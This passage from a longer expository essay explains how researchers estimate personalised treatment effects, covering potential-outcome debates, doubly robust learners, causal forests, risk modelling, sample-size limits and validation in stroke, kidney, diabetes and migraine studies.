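Dawid and Senn object to the idea of hidden types. Calling a man "helped" or "hurt" assumes that his outcome under each option was settled before anyone chose. They think this makes sense only if the present state of the world and the laws of physics completely determine the future. Even then, they find it hard to account for an adviser who is free to choose, or for things that happen to the patient after treatment. If recovery depends partly on chance, there may be no fact about what would have happened to a treated man without the drug. They add that an adviser has to act on the recovery rates anyway, so imagining the unobservable pair of outcomes is "just pointless".

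Pearl thinks that hidden details determine each outcome. In a passage he wrote with Jin Tian, quoted in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025), these details include a person's physiology, history and state of mind, and the time and manner of the treatment. On his view, researchers use probabilities only because they don't know these details, and every patient has a type even though nobody can find out what it is.

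Others use pairs of outcomes without committing to this picture. Wu and Wang treat each person's outcomes as fixed mainly as an "operational device" for reasoning about individuals. They also point out that some questions inherently refer to both outcomes. Courts ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and the family of a man who recovered may ask whether the drug saved him. This is a good reply to the charge of pointlessness, but it applies more to explaining the past than to choosing a treatment.

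Beckers agrees with Dawid that researchers shouldn't assume a hidden cause for every difference in outcome, but he thinks that statements about what would have happened can still have probabilities. If a model includes every cause of recovery, so that only chance is left, then whether a patient would recover with the drug is independent of whether he would recover without it. If such a model gave a man a 49% chance of recovery with the drug and 21% without it, there would be a 39% probability that he would recover only with the drug and an 11% probability that he would recover only without it. Beckers admits that complete models are hard to find, though he says they are available for computer programs. A patient's record is far from complete, so the wider limits of 28% to 49% helped and 0% to 21% hurt still apply to him.

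Even people who accept that each person has a pair of outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, have to decide which effect they mean. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, point out that a treatment's effect on one person can vary over time, from one run of a study to the next, and by chance. A pupil might do better under a new curriculum on most days and still do worse on the day of the test. Bynum and colleagues show that the effect on the same person can be positive under one definition and negative under another. An adviser choosing for a future patient presumably cares about the effect averaged over the ways things could go for that patient, whereas a court judging a past injury needs to know the effect on one particular occasion.

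## Estimating effects for people who share a description

Researchers can estimate the CATE without seeing both of anyone's potential outcomes, because the average of a difference equals the difference between the averages. Among people with the description *x*,

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0).

The left-hand side is the CATE. On the right-hand side, treated people can supply one average and untreated people the other.

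This works only under the assumptions that Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) list in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*. The most demanding is that, among people who share a description, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare with or without it. Random assignment secures this in a trial, but researchers who use records of ordinary care have to assume it. People of every description must also have had some chance of each option, a condition called overlap. If doctors give a drug to every patient over 80, the records contain no untreated 85-year-olds, and a model can only extrapolate from younger people.

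One person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Vaccines break this rule, because an unvaccinated child is safer in a vaccinated class. The treatment in the records must also be the same as the one being offered. Results from expert surgeons don't show how well the same operation would work if a beginner performed it.

### Two models and a subtraction

The most direct method uses two prediction models, one trained on treated people and one on untreated people. Each takes a person's features and returns an expected outcome. For a new patient, the adviser runs both models and subtracts the untreated prediction from the treated one to estimate the treatment's effect.

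However, each model makes its own errors, and subtracting one model's predictions from the other's makes those errors look like a treatment effect. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, simulated 1,000 people with a single feature that ran from −1 to 1. The treatment had no effect on anyone, but outcomes rose and fell sharply as the feature increased. People with negative values had a 10% chance of treatment, and people with positive values had 90%. The model for treated people therefore had only about 50 records on the negative side, too few to follow the rises and falls, so it smoothed them over. The model for untreated people had too few records on the positive side and fitted random noise there. Subtracting one from the other produced an apparent effect that varied with the feature.

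Kennedy thinks this is probably common. Doctors treat some kinds of patients far more often than others. A system built this way could recommend a useless drug to some patients and warn others against it.

### Correcting the models with real outcomes

A doubly robust learner uses the outcomes people actually had to correct the two models. Kennedy's version has four steps:

1. Split the records at random into three parts.
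2. Use one part to estimate π(*x*), the chance that a person with description *x* gets the treatment. Use another to fit the outcome models, μ₁(*x*) for treated people and μ₀(*x*) for untreated people.
3. For each person in the remaining part, start with μ₁(*x*) − μ₀(*x*) and add a correction. For a treated person with outcome *Y*, the correction is (*Y* − μ₁(*x*))/π(*x*). For an untreated person, it is −(*Y* − μ₀(*x*))/(1 − π(*x*)). The result is the person's pseudo-outcome.
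4. Fit a final model that predicts the pseudo-outcomes from people's features. Its prediction for a new patient is the estimated CATE.

The three parts can then swap roles, and the researcher averages the results. Dividing by the chance of treatment gives more weight to people who got an option that was rare among similar people, because they represent the many who didn't get it.

Suppose the outcome models are badly wrong about the man with the deadly disease. They estimate that men like him have a 40% chance of recovery with the drug and 30% without it, when the true rates are 49% and 21%. Subtracting one estimate from the other would put the effect at 10 points. The table shows the pseudo-outcomes for 200 such men in a trial that gave half of them the drug.

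| Result | Men | Pseudo-outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 49 | 0.10 + 0.60/0.5 = 1.30 |
| Treated, died | 51 | 0.10 − 0.40/0.5 = −0.70 |
| Untreated, recovered | 21 | 0.10 − 0.70/0.5 = −1.30 |
| Untreated, died | 79 | 0.10 + 0.30/0.5 = 0.70 |

The average is 0.28, which is correct. Only averages of pseudo-outcomes are meaningful. A pseudo-outcome of 1.30, for example, can't be any man's individual effect, which is always −1, 0 or 1.

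*A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) explains that the method is "doubly" robust because it works if either the chances of treatment or the outcome models are right. If both are wrong, their errors multiply. Suppose the researcher also put the chance of treatment at 60% instead of 50%. Between a sixth and a quarter of each outcome model's 9-point error would remain, and here the remainders partly cancel, so the average would be 28.75 points. In a randomised trial, the researcher knows the chance of treatment, so this extra error disappears. In Kennedy's simulations, methods that used the chance of treatment had far less bias than simple subtraction, with squared bias up to 100 times smaller.

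Dividing by the chance of treatment can also create false differences. If only 2% of some kind of patient get the drug, the correction multiplies each treated patient's prediction error by 50, so one unexpected recovery can make the drug look very effective for all similar patients. *CATE meets ML* (2021) warns that extreme estimates of the chance of treatment can produce very large pseudo-outcomes. Double robustness does not help if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records.

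### Searching for groups that respond differently

A causal forest is a collection of causal trees. A causal tree is a decision tree that looks for questions separating people whom the treatment helps a lot from people whom it helps less. For each possible question, the software calculates the effect on each side, as the treated people's average outcome minus the untreated people's. It picks the question with the highest value of

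share on one side × share on the other × (difference in effects)².

It then repeats the search within each group. A new patient's estimate is the treated average minus the untreated average in the final group he falls into. The forest in Wager and Athey's *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) averages the estimates of many trees, each grown on a random subsample of the records. Wager and Athey point out that a tree's groups can be narrow along features where the effect changes quickly and wide along features that hardly matter, which a fixed measure of similarity cannot achieve.

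The search can find differences that don't exist. Suppose the drug adds the same 28 points to every man's chance of recovery, and a trial of 2,000 men recorded 100 irrelevant yes-or-no traits, each dividing the men in half. By chance alone, the trait with the largest apparent difference would typically show a gap of about 11 points, such as 33.5 in one half and 22.5 in the other. A tree would divide the men by that trait and report both figures as effects. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, explain that such trees systematically overestimate above-average effects and underestimate below-average ones.

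The usual remedy is "honest" estimation, which uses some records to choose how to group people and others to estimate each group's effect. On average, this would eliminate the 11-point gap. But the search for groups then has fewer records, so it misses more real differences. Hou and Fernández-Loría consider a treatment that helps people with one particular trait and harms everyone else by the same amount. A tree that divides people by any other trait will estimate an effect near zero for everybody, and honest trees make this mistake more often. Across 7,500 benchmark datasets, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of ordinary ones.

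Hou and Fernández-Loría conclude that researchers should choose between the two by testing them. Caution has an advantage when the advice is for one patient. If researchers miss a real difference between patients like him and the wider group, he still gets the option that is best for the wider group, but if they find a difference that doesn't exist, their advice can move him away from that option for no reason.

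### Starting from the patient's risk

Risk modelling doesn't search for differences in effect at all. Researchers predict each patient's baseline risk, the chance of a bad outcome without treatment, and apply a roughly constant relative effect estimated from the whole trial. The absolute benefit is the baseline risk multiplied by the relative reduction. This is the arithmetic for a treatment that cuts risk by 25%:

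| Baseline risk | Risk with treatment | Points saved | Patients treated to prevent one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 200 |
| 10% | 7.5% | 2.5 | 40 |
| 40% | 30% | 10 | 10 |

If the treatment also caused an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients, it would do more harm than good to anyone with a baseline risk below 4%. The same relative effect can therefore justify opposite advice to different patients.

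Risk modelling needs much less data because everyone in the trial helps to estimate the relative effect. Researchers can also check its predictions of baseline risk against what happens to untreated people. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert panel in 2020 recommended risk modelling for any trial that finds an overall effect.

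The differences between patients in the table depend on the assumption that the relative effect is constant, which can be false. Researchers can test it by comparing treated and untreated people within, for example, each quarter of predicted risk. Selby and colleagues reviewed 31 such analyses, 23 of which reported that effects varied. In 13 of these, only the absolute benefit varied, as a constant relative effect would imply. In the other ten, the relative effect seemed to vary too. It was larger for high-risk patients in five, but only medium-risk patients benefited in three and only the lowest-risk patients in two. In those last five, the simple multiplication would have predicted the largest benefit for high-risk patients, who seemed to get none. The method also gives the same estimate for two patients whose risks are equal for different reasons, even if the drug acts on only one of the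 causes.

### Why a difference needs 16 times the data

A trial that measures an average effect well may be far too small to show whether the effect differs between two kinds of people. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, derives this from the standard errors. Take a trial of *N* people, half of them treated, whose outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. Each average comes from *N*/2 people, so the standard error of the average effect is

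√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

Now divide the participants into two equal halves, such as women and men, and subtract one half's effect from the other's. This calculation uses four averages, each from *N*/4 people, and its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*,

which is twice as large. Suppose the true difference is half the average effect, for instance because the treatment adds 25 points for women and 15 for men. A quantity half as big with twice the error is four times harder to distinguish from zero. Since errors shrink with the square root of the sample, the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many people.

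The factor depends on how much the effects differ. If they are 30 and 10, the difference equals the average and the factor is 4. If they are 40 and 0, the difference is twice the average and the factor is 1. But smaller differences seem to be usual, and *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also notes that they are often modest.

Researchers commonly plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting its average effect. In Gelman's example, that trial has only a 10% chance of detecting a difference in effect between two groups that is half as large as the average effect. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true difference, because only estimates much larger than the true difference reach statistical significance. An adviser who relied only on significant differences would usually miss the real ones and greatly overstate those he found.

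### The best possible rate

Patients differ in many measurements at once. To estimate the effect at every combination of *d* features, such as age, weight and blood pressure, researchers have to use data from people with similar values. How much those values can differ depends on how gradually the effect changes. Statisticians describe this with a smoothness γ. The higher γ is, the better a simple curve fits the effect over a small range of values.

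In a neighbourhood of width *h*, the curve is off by about *h*^γ. The neighbourhood contains about *nh*^*d* of the *n* people in the data, so random error adds about 1/√(*nh*^*d*). Narrowing it improves the fit but increases the random error. The best compromise makes the two about equal, at *h* = *n*^(−1/(2γ+*d*)), and the error is then about

*n*^(−γ/(2γ+*d*)).

*Minimax rates for heterogeneous causal effect estimation* (Kennedy, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can do better than this rate across all effects of a given smoothness, and gives a method that achieves it under certain conditions. The table uses γ = 2, which roughly means that the effect's slope never jumps.

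| Features | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None (average effect only) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 5 | 23 times | about 32,000 times |
| 10 | 128 times | 10 million times |

This is so slow because people can differ in so many ways. The rate would be the same even if a researcher could see both potential outcomes for everyone in the data.

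The rate gets worse when the chance of treatment and the outcomes of untreated people change abruptly from one kind of patient to the next. Let *s* be the average smoothness of these two quantities. If *s* is below (*d*/4)/(1 + *d*/2γ), the best attainable error shrinks only as

*n*^(−1/(1 + *d*/2γ + *d*/4*s*)).

With γ = 2 and ten features, the threshold is about 0.71. At *s* = 0.5, halving the error takes about 360 times the data, instead of the 128 times it takes above the threshold. This problem affects records of ordinary care but not trials that give everyone the same chance of treatment, because a constant chance is perfectly smooth.

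These are worst cases, in which the effect may depend on every feature. If it depends on only a few of them in a simple way, Kennedy showed in 2020 that the squared error grows only with the logarithm of the number of recorded features, or with the square of that logarithm. But the researcher has to assume that the effect is that simple.

### Small average errors and large individual ones

Kennedy and colleagues studied the error at one fixed description. Liu and Neykov (2026), in *Global minimax rates for heterogeneous treatment effect estimation*, found the same rates for the error averaged over all descriptions. The rate for the largest error at any description is worse by only a logarithmic factor. So in principle, a well-designed method needn't be much less accurate for the patient with the largest error than for the average patient.

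Causal trees can fall far short of this. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2026) proves that their largest error across descriptions can shrink more slowly than any power of *n*, even when treatment is randomly assigned and has the same effect on everyone. For any *b* between 0 and 1, however large the trial, there remains some chance that an honest tree's largest error is at least about *n*^(−*b*/2), the typical error of an average over *n*^*b* people. With *b* = 1/4, a trial of a million people may give somebody an estimate about as noisy as one from 32 people.

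When there are no real differences to find, random noise determines which question looks best, and that question often separates a few people at the edge of a feature's range from everyone else. The tree then bases its estimate for anyone in that group on those few records. Honest estimation barely helps, because the group is still tiny. In simulations of 1,000 people, Cattaneo and colleagues found that errors were smallest in the middle of the range and grew towards the edges and with deeper trees. They found the same pattern using the features of participants in a job-training experiment, after shuffling them to remove any connection with outcomes.

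The average error over everyone can still be small, since few people have extreme characteristics. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could approve a system that is unreliable for the very old or for people with extreme test results.

The theorem covers single trees with no restriction on how lopsided a split can be. Wager and Athey's guarantees for forests assume that every split leaves at least a fixed share of the records on each side, which rules out splitting off just a few records from a large group. Many users instead set a fixed minimum group size. That prevents the worst cases in a given dataset, but the minimum would have to grow with the data for the error to keep shrinking. Larger groups can also hide a small group of people who really do respond differently.

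### What unlimited data would leave unknown

With unlimited records and a perfect method, an adviser would know the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) exactly for every description. Hou and Fernández-Loría interpret the CATE as the effect for any individual with the described features because, they say, no model can do better. It is the best available prediction, but people who share every recorded feature can still respond differently.

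An effect may vary among people who share a description because they differ in features nobody recorded, or because it depends on the occasion or on chance. Bynum and colleagues also list errors in measuring the outcome as a source of variation, and point out that researchers usually can't fully separate these sources and have to assume which are present. The adviser may therefore be unable to tell whether another question or test would improve the prediction.

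In the earlier example of a gene carried by half the men, the drug raises carriers' recovery rate by 86 points and lowers everyone else's by 30. If the records don't include the gene, the estimate for every man will be about 28 points, the average of the two effects. More records of the same kind will make that estimate more precise, but they won't show that half the men should avoid the drug.

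## Testing personalised treatment estimates in real trials

Researchers can't observe a treatment's effect on one patient, but they can check their estimates for groups. They group the participants of a randomised trial by the benefit a model predicted for them, then compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated people within each group. Suppose the model predicts that a drug will raise the recovery rate in one group by 10 percentage points. If 50% of the treated people recovered and 40% of the untreated, the prediction was right for the group on average. Some members may still have gained far more than others, and the drug may have harmed a few.

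### Scoring predictions of benefit

A model has good discrimination for benefit if it ranks people correctly, from those who gain most to those who gain least. It has good calibration for benefit if the sizes of the predicted gains are right. A model that predicted twice each person's true gain would rank patients perfectly, but it would recommend a drug with side effects to people whose real gain was too small to justify them. These terms come from *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* (Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), which also uses "decision accuracy" for a model's ability to identify the people whose gain is large enough to make treatment worthwhile.

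Efthimiou and colleagues warn that a model that predicts outcomes well can still predict the benefit of treatment poorly. For example, suppose a patient's risk of death is 40% without treatment and 38% with it. A model that estimates these risks at 39% and 40% is within two points on each, but it predicts that treatment slightly raises the patient's risk when it actually lowers it slightly.

The c-for-benefit score measures discrimination. Researchers match each treated participant with an untreated one who has the same predicted benefit. If only the treated person does well, the pair counts as a benefit. If only the untreated person does well, it counts as a harm. If both fare the same, it counts as no effect. They then compare pairs that had different results. The score is the share of these comparisons in which the pair with the better result also had the higher predicted benefit. Guessing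 gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Even an excellent model will usually score far below 1, because each pair consists of two different people and chance affects both. Suppose every patient has a 40% risk of death without treatment, and treatment cuts it to 30% for half of them and does nothing for the rest. A model that put everyone in the correct half would score only about 0.53, counting ties as half right. Only a very large trial could distinguish that score from guessing.

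### Seventeen methods and two aspirin trials

Chen and colleagues used two of the largest trials available, both of which tested aspirin in people who had probably just had a stroke. The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial enrolled 21,106 in China. Aspirin had a small average benefit, with about 13 fewer patients in every 1,000 dead or dependent on others after several weeks or months.

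The 17 methods ranged from pairs of simple regressions to causal forests and neural networks. Each used at least 16 facts recorded when patients joined, such as age, blood pressure and whether they were conscious. Chen and colleagues trained each method on a random two-thirds of a trial's patients, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with many other random splits. They also trained the methods on European patients and tested them on patients elsewhere. In further tests, they pooled the two trials, and trained on each trial to predict effects in the other.

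The estimates often looked convincing on the training data. Patients for whom a model predicted harm from aspirin did worse with it than without it, and those for whom it predicted a benefit did better. This pattern disappeared among new patients. The table gives results for six of the methods in the International Stroke Trial, with death or dependency after six months as the outcome.

| Method | c-for-benefit, training patients | c-for-benefit, new patients | Calibration score, new patients |
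|---|---|---|---|
| Two random forests, subtracted | 0.972 | 0.491 | −5.86 |
| Doubly robust learner with random forests | 0.849 | 0.496 | −5.36 |
| Two logistic regressions, subtracted | 0.541 | 0.502 | −1.70 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.05 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | −0.01 |
| X-learner with Bayesian trees | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.43 |

The random forests scored 0.972 in training because they had partly memorised the outcomes. If a treated man died, the forest for treated people predicted a high risk for anyone with his features, and the scoring counted his death as a success for that estimate. The same forests did no better than guessing on new patients.

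The calibration score compares a model's errors with the errors of assuming that aspirin had the same average effect in every group. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does only as well as the average scores 0. Of the 16 methods with a calibration score, 14 scored below zero on new patients, so the average would have been a better guide. The two random forests had nearly seven times as much error as the average.

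The last method in the table, an X-learner, fills in each person's missing outcome with a prediction and then models the resulting differences. It held up best here, but with 17 methods, one may do well by luck. Every method also behaved differently on new patients than in training when tested across the two trials. Chen and colleagues concluded that none was consistently reliable. Even the simple regressions accurately predicted who would die or become dependent, so the problem was not poor prediction of outcomes.

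### Whether aspirin's effect varies at all

These failures may have occurred because the methods are bad at finding differences between patients, or because aspirin's effect varies little with the facts these trials recorded. Chen and colleagues explored this with simulated trials, in which they set the treatment's effect on each patient. When the regressions had the right form for the simulated data, they estimated the effects accurately, while the causal forest and the pair of random forests did poorly. The gap between training and new patients appeared only for the methods that did poorly, which suggests that the check works. But the models failed to capture the treatment's effects when the recorded facts had almost no influence on them.

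The real trials may well resemble that last case. Chen and colleagues cite evidence, which they call only suggestive, that aspirin acts less strongly on the blood of postmenopausal women than on that of men.

The trials were also small for this purpose, despite their 40,000 patients. A third of the International Stroke Trial is about 6,100 patients with complete records. In a sample of that size, the standard error of an average effect is up to 1.3 percentage points, as large as aspirin's whole effect. The standard error of the difference in effect between two halves of the sample is up to 2.6 points. Even if aspirin benefited one half of the patients by 2.6 points and the other half not at all, a single test on this many people would usually fail to detect the difference.

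The study is therefore weak evidence about treatments whose effects vary a lot. It is much stronger evidence that a wide spread of personal estimates doesn't by itself prove that effects vary, since all 17 methods produced one. A doctor who trusted those estimates would have withheld aspirin from patients it was predicted to harm. Chen and colleagues point out that if aspirin helps everyone a little, those patients would have been worse off than if everyone had been treated.

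### Credible and doubtful claims

Selby and colleagues looked at a much wider range of treatments. They reviewed 65 reports covering 162 randomised trials and distinguished risk models from effect models, which estimate a treatment's effect directly from many features. Some reports contained both kinds of model.

| | Risk models | Effect models |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed that effects varied | 23 | 31 |
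| Made a credible claim | 20 (87% of claims) | 10 (32% of claims) |

The reviewers rated a claim as more credible if the researchers had tested few features, had earlier evidence for them, had not picked cut-off points to suit the data, and had shown that chance was an unlikely explanation. A risk model tests only one feature, the risk score, and there is good reason to expect larger absolute benefits at higher risk. It therefore does well on these criteria almost by design, as Selby and colleagues acknowledge. Two of the four reviewers had also helped produce the guidance that recommends risk modelling. The 87% measures how plausible the claims were, not how many proved true for new patients.

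Effect models could receive a better rating if they performed well on patients from outside the original data, but only ten of the 41 analyses included such a test. Nine of those ten were rated credible, and the exception was an earlier analysis of the International Stroke Trial. This is encouraging, although researchers may be less likely to publish a model that fails.

One of the nine pooled six trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia. Its effect model predicted no benefit from the drugs for nearly half the patients, those with lower levels of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, and the prediction held in two further trials. The researchers also applied existing risk models, which didn't include the marker and did less well. Of the 65 reports, 24 had findings that were both credible and large enough to justify different treatment for different patients.

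Other effect models seem to have found patterns in noise. Twelve of the analyses concerned trials in which the treatment had made no difference overall, and 11 of these analyses reported that it helped some patients more than others. The reviewers found three of these findings credible.

Researchers who analysed the same trials sometimes reached opposite conclusions. Two teams applied causal forests to the same pair of trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment, and only one found that the effect varied between patients. Two other teams analysed a trial that compared dabigatran with warfarin for preventing strokes. The first reported that three patient characteristics changed which drug worked better, while the second tried four machine-learning methods and found no sign of any difference between patients. In another report, one algorithm's answer depended on the random number used to start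 it. A patient's personalised recommendation could therefore depend on which team analysed the trial, or on that random number.

### Corticosteroids for a kidney disease

IgA nephropathy is an immune disease that can destroy the kidneys. Corticosteroids may slow it, but trials have produced conflicting results about whether they work, and the drugs' side effects can be life-threatening. Hölscher, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, trained an X-learner on 464 patients and tested it on 558 others. The model used clinical data, pathologists' scores and computer measurements of kidney biopsies.

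Corticosteroids made no significant difference to the patients as a whole. In the third of new patients with the highest predicted benefit, those who took the drugs went an estimated 0.43 years (about five months) longer without kidney failure or the loss of half their kidney function than those who did not, over five years of follow-up (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.73 years). In the other two-thirds, the estimated difference was almost exactly zero. The c-for-benefit was 0.60 (interval 0.53 to 0.67), which is higher than any method's score on new patients in the aspirin table, though Hölscher and colleagues calculated it somewhat differently.

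Unlike the aspirin trials, Hölscher and colleagues' evidence has the weakness that doctors had chosen who took corticosteroids. Perhaps they gave the drugs to patients with a better outlook for reasons missing from the records. The researchers adjusted for the recorded differences and estimated that a single hidden factor would have to be fairly strongly linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away the result. Of the 558 new patients, only 112 took corticosteroids and only 49 reached the harmful outcome. The model also overestimated the benefit for the third of patients with the lowest predictions, and the outcome it predicts doesn't include side effects. Hölscher and colleagues call for randomised trials before doctors rely on it.

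### Choosing among five diabetes drugs

A model for type 2 diabetes has passed a harder test. Dennis, Young and colleagues built it to predict which of five classes of drug would lower a patient's blood sugar most (*A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing*, 2025). They measured blood sugar by HbA1c, which reflects the average level over recent months. The model uses nine facts clinics already collect, including age, sex, weight relative to height and kidney function. They trained it on about 100,000 occasions when patients in England started one of the drugs.

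In records from other regions and later years, patients who happened to start the drug the model ranked first had an HbA1c about 5 mmol/mol lower after a year than similar patients who started a different drug. They were less likely to reach a dangerously high level within five years, but their risk of death was about the same.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the model on data from three randomised trials. In one of them, TriMaster, each participant took three of the drug classes in random order, so the researchers could compare the same person's results on different drugs. The model predicted that the drug it recommended in each comparison would do better by an average of 2.3 mmol/mol. The actual advantage was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.4), and few models of treatment effects have come this close in a trial.

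The gain was still much smaller than in the records. Mori, Herder and colleagues (2026), in *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, note that the trial participants were a more selective group and started with lower blood sugar. The average gain of 1.9 mmol/mol is also below the 3 mmol/mol that Dennis and colleagues treat as the smallest difference that matters to a patient, but that average includes comparisons where the model predicted hardly any difference between the drugs.

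Part of the advantage may also come from prescribing fewer DPP-4 inhibitors overall, which doesn't require individual predictions. This class of drugs was the most common choice in the records used to build the model, with 39,011 of the 100,107 prescriptions, but the model ranked it first on only 12 of 212,166 occasions. The rest of the ranking does differ between people. The model ranked another class, GLP-1 receptor agonists, first on 72% of the occasions when a woman started a drug, and on only 9% of those when a man did.

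### When personalising pays

A treatment's effect can vary a great deal without giving anyone a reason to choose differently. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, define the gain from personalising as

average outcome under the best personalised rule − average outcome if everyone gets the best single option.

Personalising treatment improves outcomes only when the best option differs between people. In the earlier example of a gene carried by half the men, the drug raises the recovery rate from 12% to 98% among carriers and lowers it from 30% to 0% among the others. If all the men take it, 49% recover. If only carriers take it, 64% recover, so personalising gains 15 points. If the drug instead raised the others' recovery rate from 30% to 40%, its effect would still vary between the two groups, from 86 points to 10, but every man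 should take it and a genetic test would not improve recovery.

A diabetes trial described by Mori and colleagues recruited 239 people with one of two proposed subtypes of type 2 diabetes, one marked by a lack of insulin and the other by resistance to it. A GLP-1 receptor agonist lowered HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, by 8.6 mmol/mol more than an SGLT2 inhibitor did in the first subtype and by 7.8 mmol/mol more in the second. The difference between those figures was not statistically significant. Even if it were real, knowing a patient's subtype would not have changed which drug to choose for lowering blood sugar, because the same drug worked better in both subtypes.

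In theory, the best personalised rule can never do worse than the best single treatment, because giving everyone the same treatment is one of the possible rules. In practice, researchers have to estimate both from limited data, and a rule learned from too few people can do worse than giving everyone the same treatment.

Li and Brunskill's test uses existing data to estimate how much a personalised rule would improve on giving everyone the best single option. It randomly divides the records into three parts. It uses one part to find the rule and the best single option, another to model outcomes, and the third to compare the two choices, with a doubly robust correction. The parts then swap roles, and the test averages the results over many random divisions. It uses separate records for each step because a rule tends to look better on the records used to find it than on new ones.

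Li and Brunskill applied the test to four datasets:

- **Depression.** Patients had received a drug, psychotherapy or both. The test found no significant gain from personalising.
- **Online courses.** Almost 200,000 students had received one of several prompts meant to help them finish, or none. Personalising raised the completion rate by an estimated 0.18 percentage points, give or take 0.26, so any gain was tiny.
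- **Jokes.** Choosing a joke by a person's ratings of 90 others beat giving everyone the most popular one, by 0.13 points out of 5. This gain was clearly significant.
- **Job training.** The test found a gain of about $10 a week in wages from choosing participants by age. But the researchers had altered the wages of 18- and 19-year-olds so that training would harm them, so this result checks the test and says little about job training.

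How the data are randomly divided can determine the result, which may help explain why teams disagree about the same trial. When a simpler test that divides the records only once was repeated with different random divisions, it found a significant gain for depression in 8% of them and missed the gain in the job-training data in 11%.

A negative result covers only the kinds of rule the researchers tried. It doesn't prove that no personalised rule would help, especially in a dataset as small as the one on depression, which had about 650 patients. The proof that the test rarely gives false alarms assumes that one option is the best on average, so it doesn't cover cases where the average effect is zero, such as a treatment that helps women as much as it harms men. Personalising could matter most in those cases.

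### Randomising the choice itself

The most direct test of a model that helps choose treatments is to assign its use at random. Mori and colleagues, including Dennis, propose randomly assigning some healthcare providers to use the diabetes model and others to continue as usual. The trial of PETRUSHKA, the antidepressant tool, randomised individual patients.

Without such a trial, the benefit claimed for a model may rest largely on the model's own predictions. In *Machine prescription for chronic migraine*, Stubberud, Gray and colleagues (2022) used the records of 1,446 patients at a London clinic to rank ten kinds of preventive treatment for each person. They estimated that trying treatments in the model's order would shorten the time to a successful one by 35%, or nearly four months, compared with following guidelines. But they based this estimate on response rates that the model had predicted.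 Among patients kept out of the training data, those the model rated as good candidates for a treatment had an actual response rate only 3.4 percentage points above the overall rate.

A comparison with usual care also doesn't show what caused any improvement. PETRUSHKA's advantage may come partly from asking patients about side effects, or from steering doctors towards drugs that work better for most people. It is unclear how much its predictions about the individual contributed. A third group of patients, who all received the best single drug unless they had a reason to avoid it, would separate these possibilities.

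Such a trial would have to be large, because the personalised rule and the single best drug will often agree. If they agree for 70% of patients, and the personalised choice is 10 points better for the other 30%, the difference between the groups would be only 3 points. Detecting 3 points takes about 11 times as many people as detecting 10. Researchers could randomise far fewer people by running the model on everyone first and including only the patients for whom the two choices differ.

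## Learning how one person responds from that person's own record

A patient with a long-term illness can often try a treatment several times, so an adviser can learn from the patient's own results as well as other people's. Doctors do this informally when they prescribe a drug, see whether the patient improves, and call her a "responder" if she does. But she might have improved without the drug, and a drug that helped her once may not help her again.

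In *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, Senn (2018) criticises researchers who assume that a person's response to treatment is a stable trait, perhaps due to an undiscovered gene. He describes a trial in which 71 patients took a higher and a lower dose of a drug at different times. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher one. The other eight responded only to the lower dose, which makes little sense if response is a stable trait, since more of the drug should work at least as well. The most likely explanation is that the same person responds on some occasions and not on others.

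The results weren't pure chance, though. If each patient's two results had been unrelated, about 13 patients would have responded to both doses instead of 20. The patients differed in some lasting way, but the difference may have been how ill they were rather than how the drug affected them. A patient with mild disease might count as a responder on any treatment.

Counting responders also requires a threshold, which can mislead. Senn (2019) cites a review of 23 headache studies with 6,000 patients. Two hours after taking paracetamol, 59% of people had no headache or only a mild one, compared with 49% after a placebo, and the reviewers concluded that 10% had benefited. But suppose headaches take three hours to fade on average, with the same chance of fading at every moment. About 49% will fade within two hours. If paracetamol shortens every headache by a quarter, that figure rises to 59%,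 even though everybody has benefited. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* gives a similar warning about Alzheimer's drugs, where a trivial effect could push borderline patients past the threshold.

### Four sources of variation

Patients in an antidepressant trial end up with different scores for four reasons. The drug may work better than the placebo on average. Some patients are more depressed than others whatever they take. Each patient's symptoms rise and fall from week to week. The drug may also consistently do more for some patients than for others, which statisticians call a patient-by-treatment interaction. Some patients can be lasting "responders" only if this interaction exists, and researchers need to treat the same people repeatedly to isolate it.

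| Design | Each patient takes | What researchers can separate from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial | The drug or the placebo | The drug's average effect |
| Crossover trial | Both, once each | Also, lasting differences in how ill patients are |
| Repeated crossover trial | Both, at least twice each | Also, the patient-by-treatment interaction |

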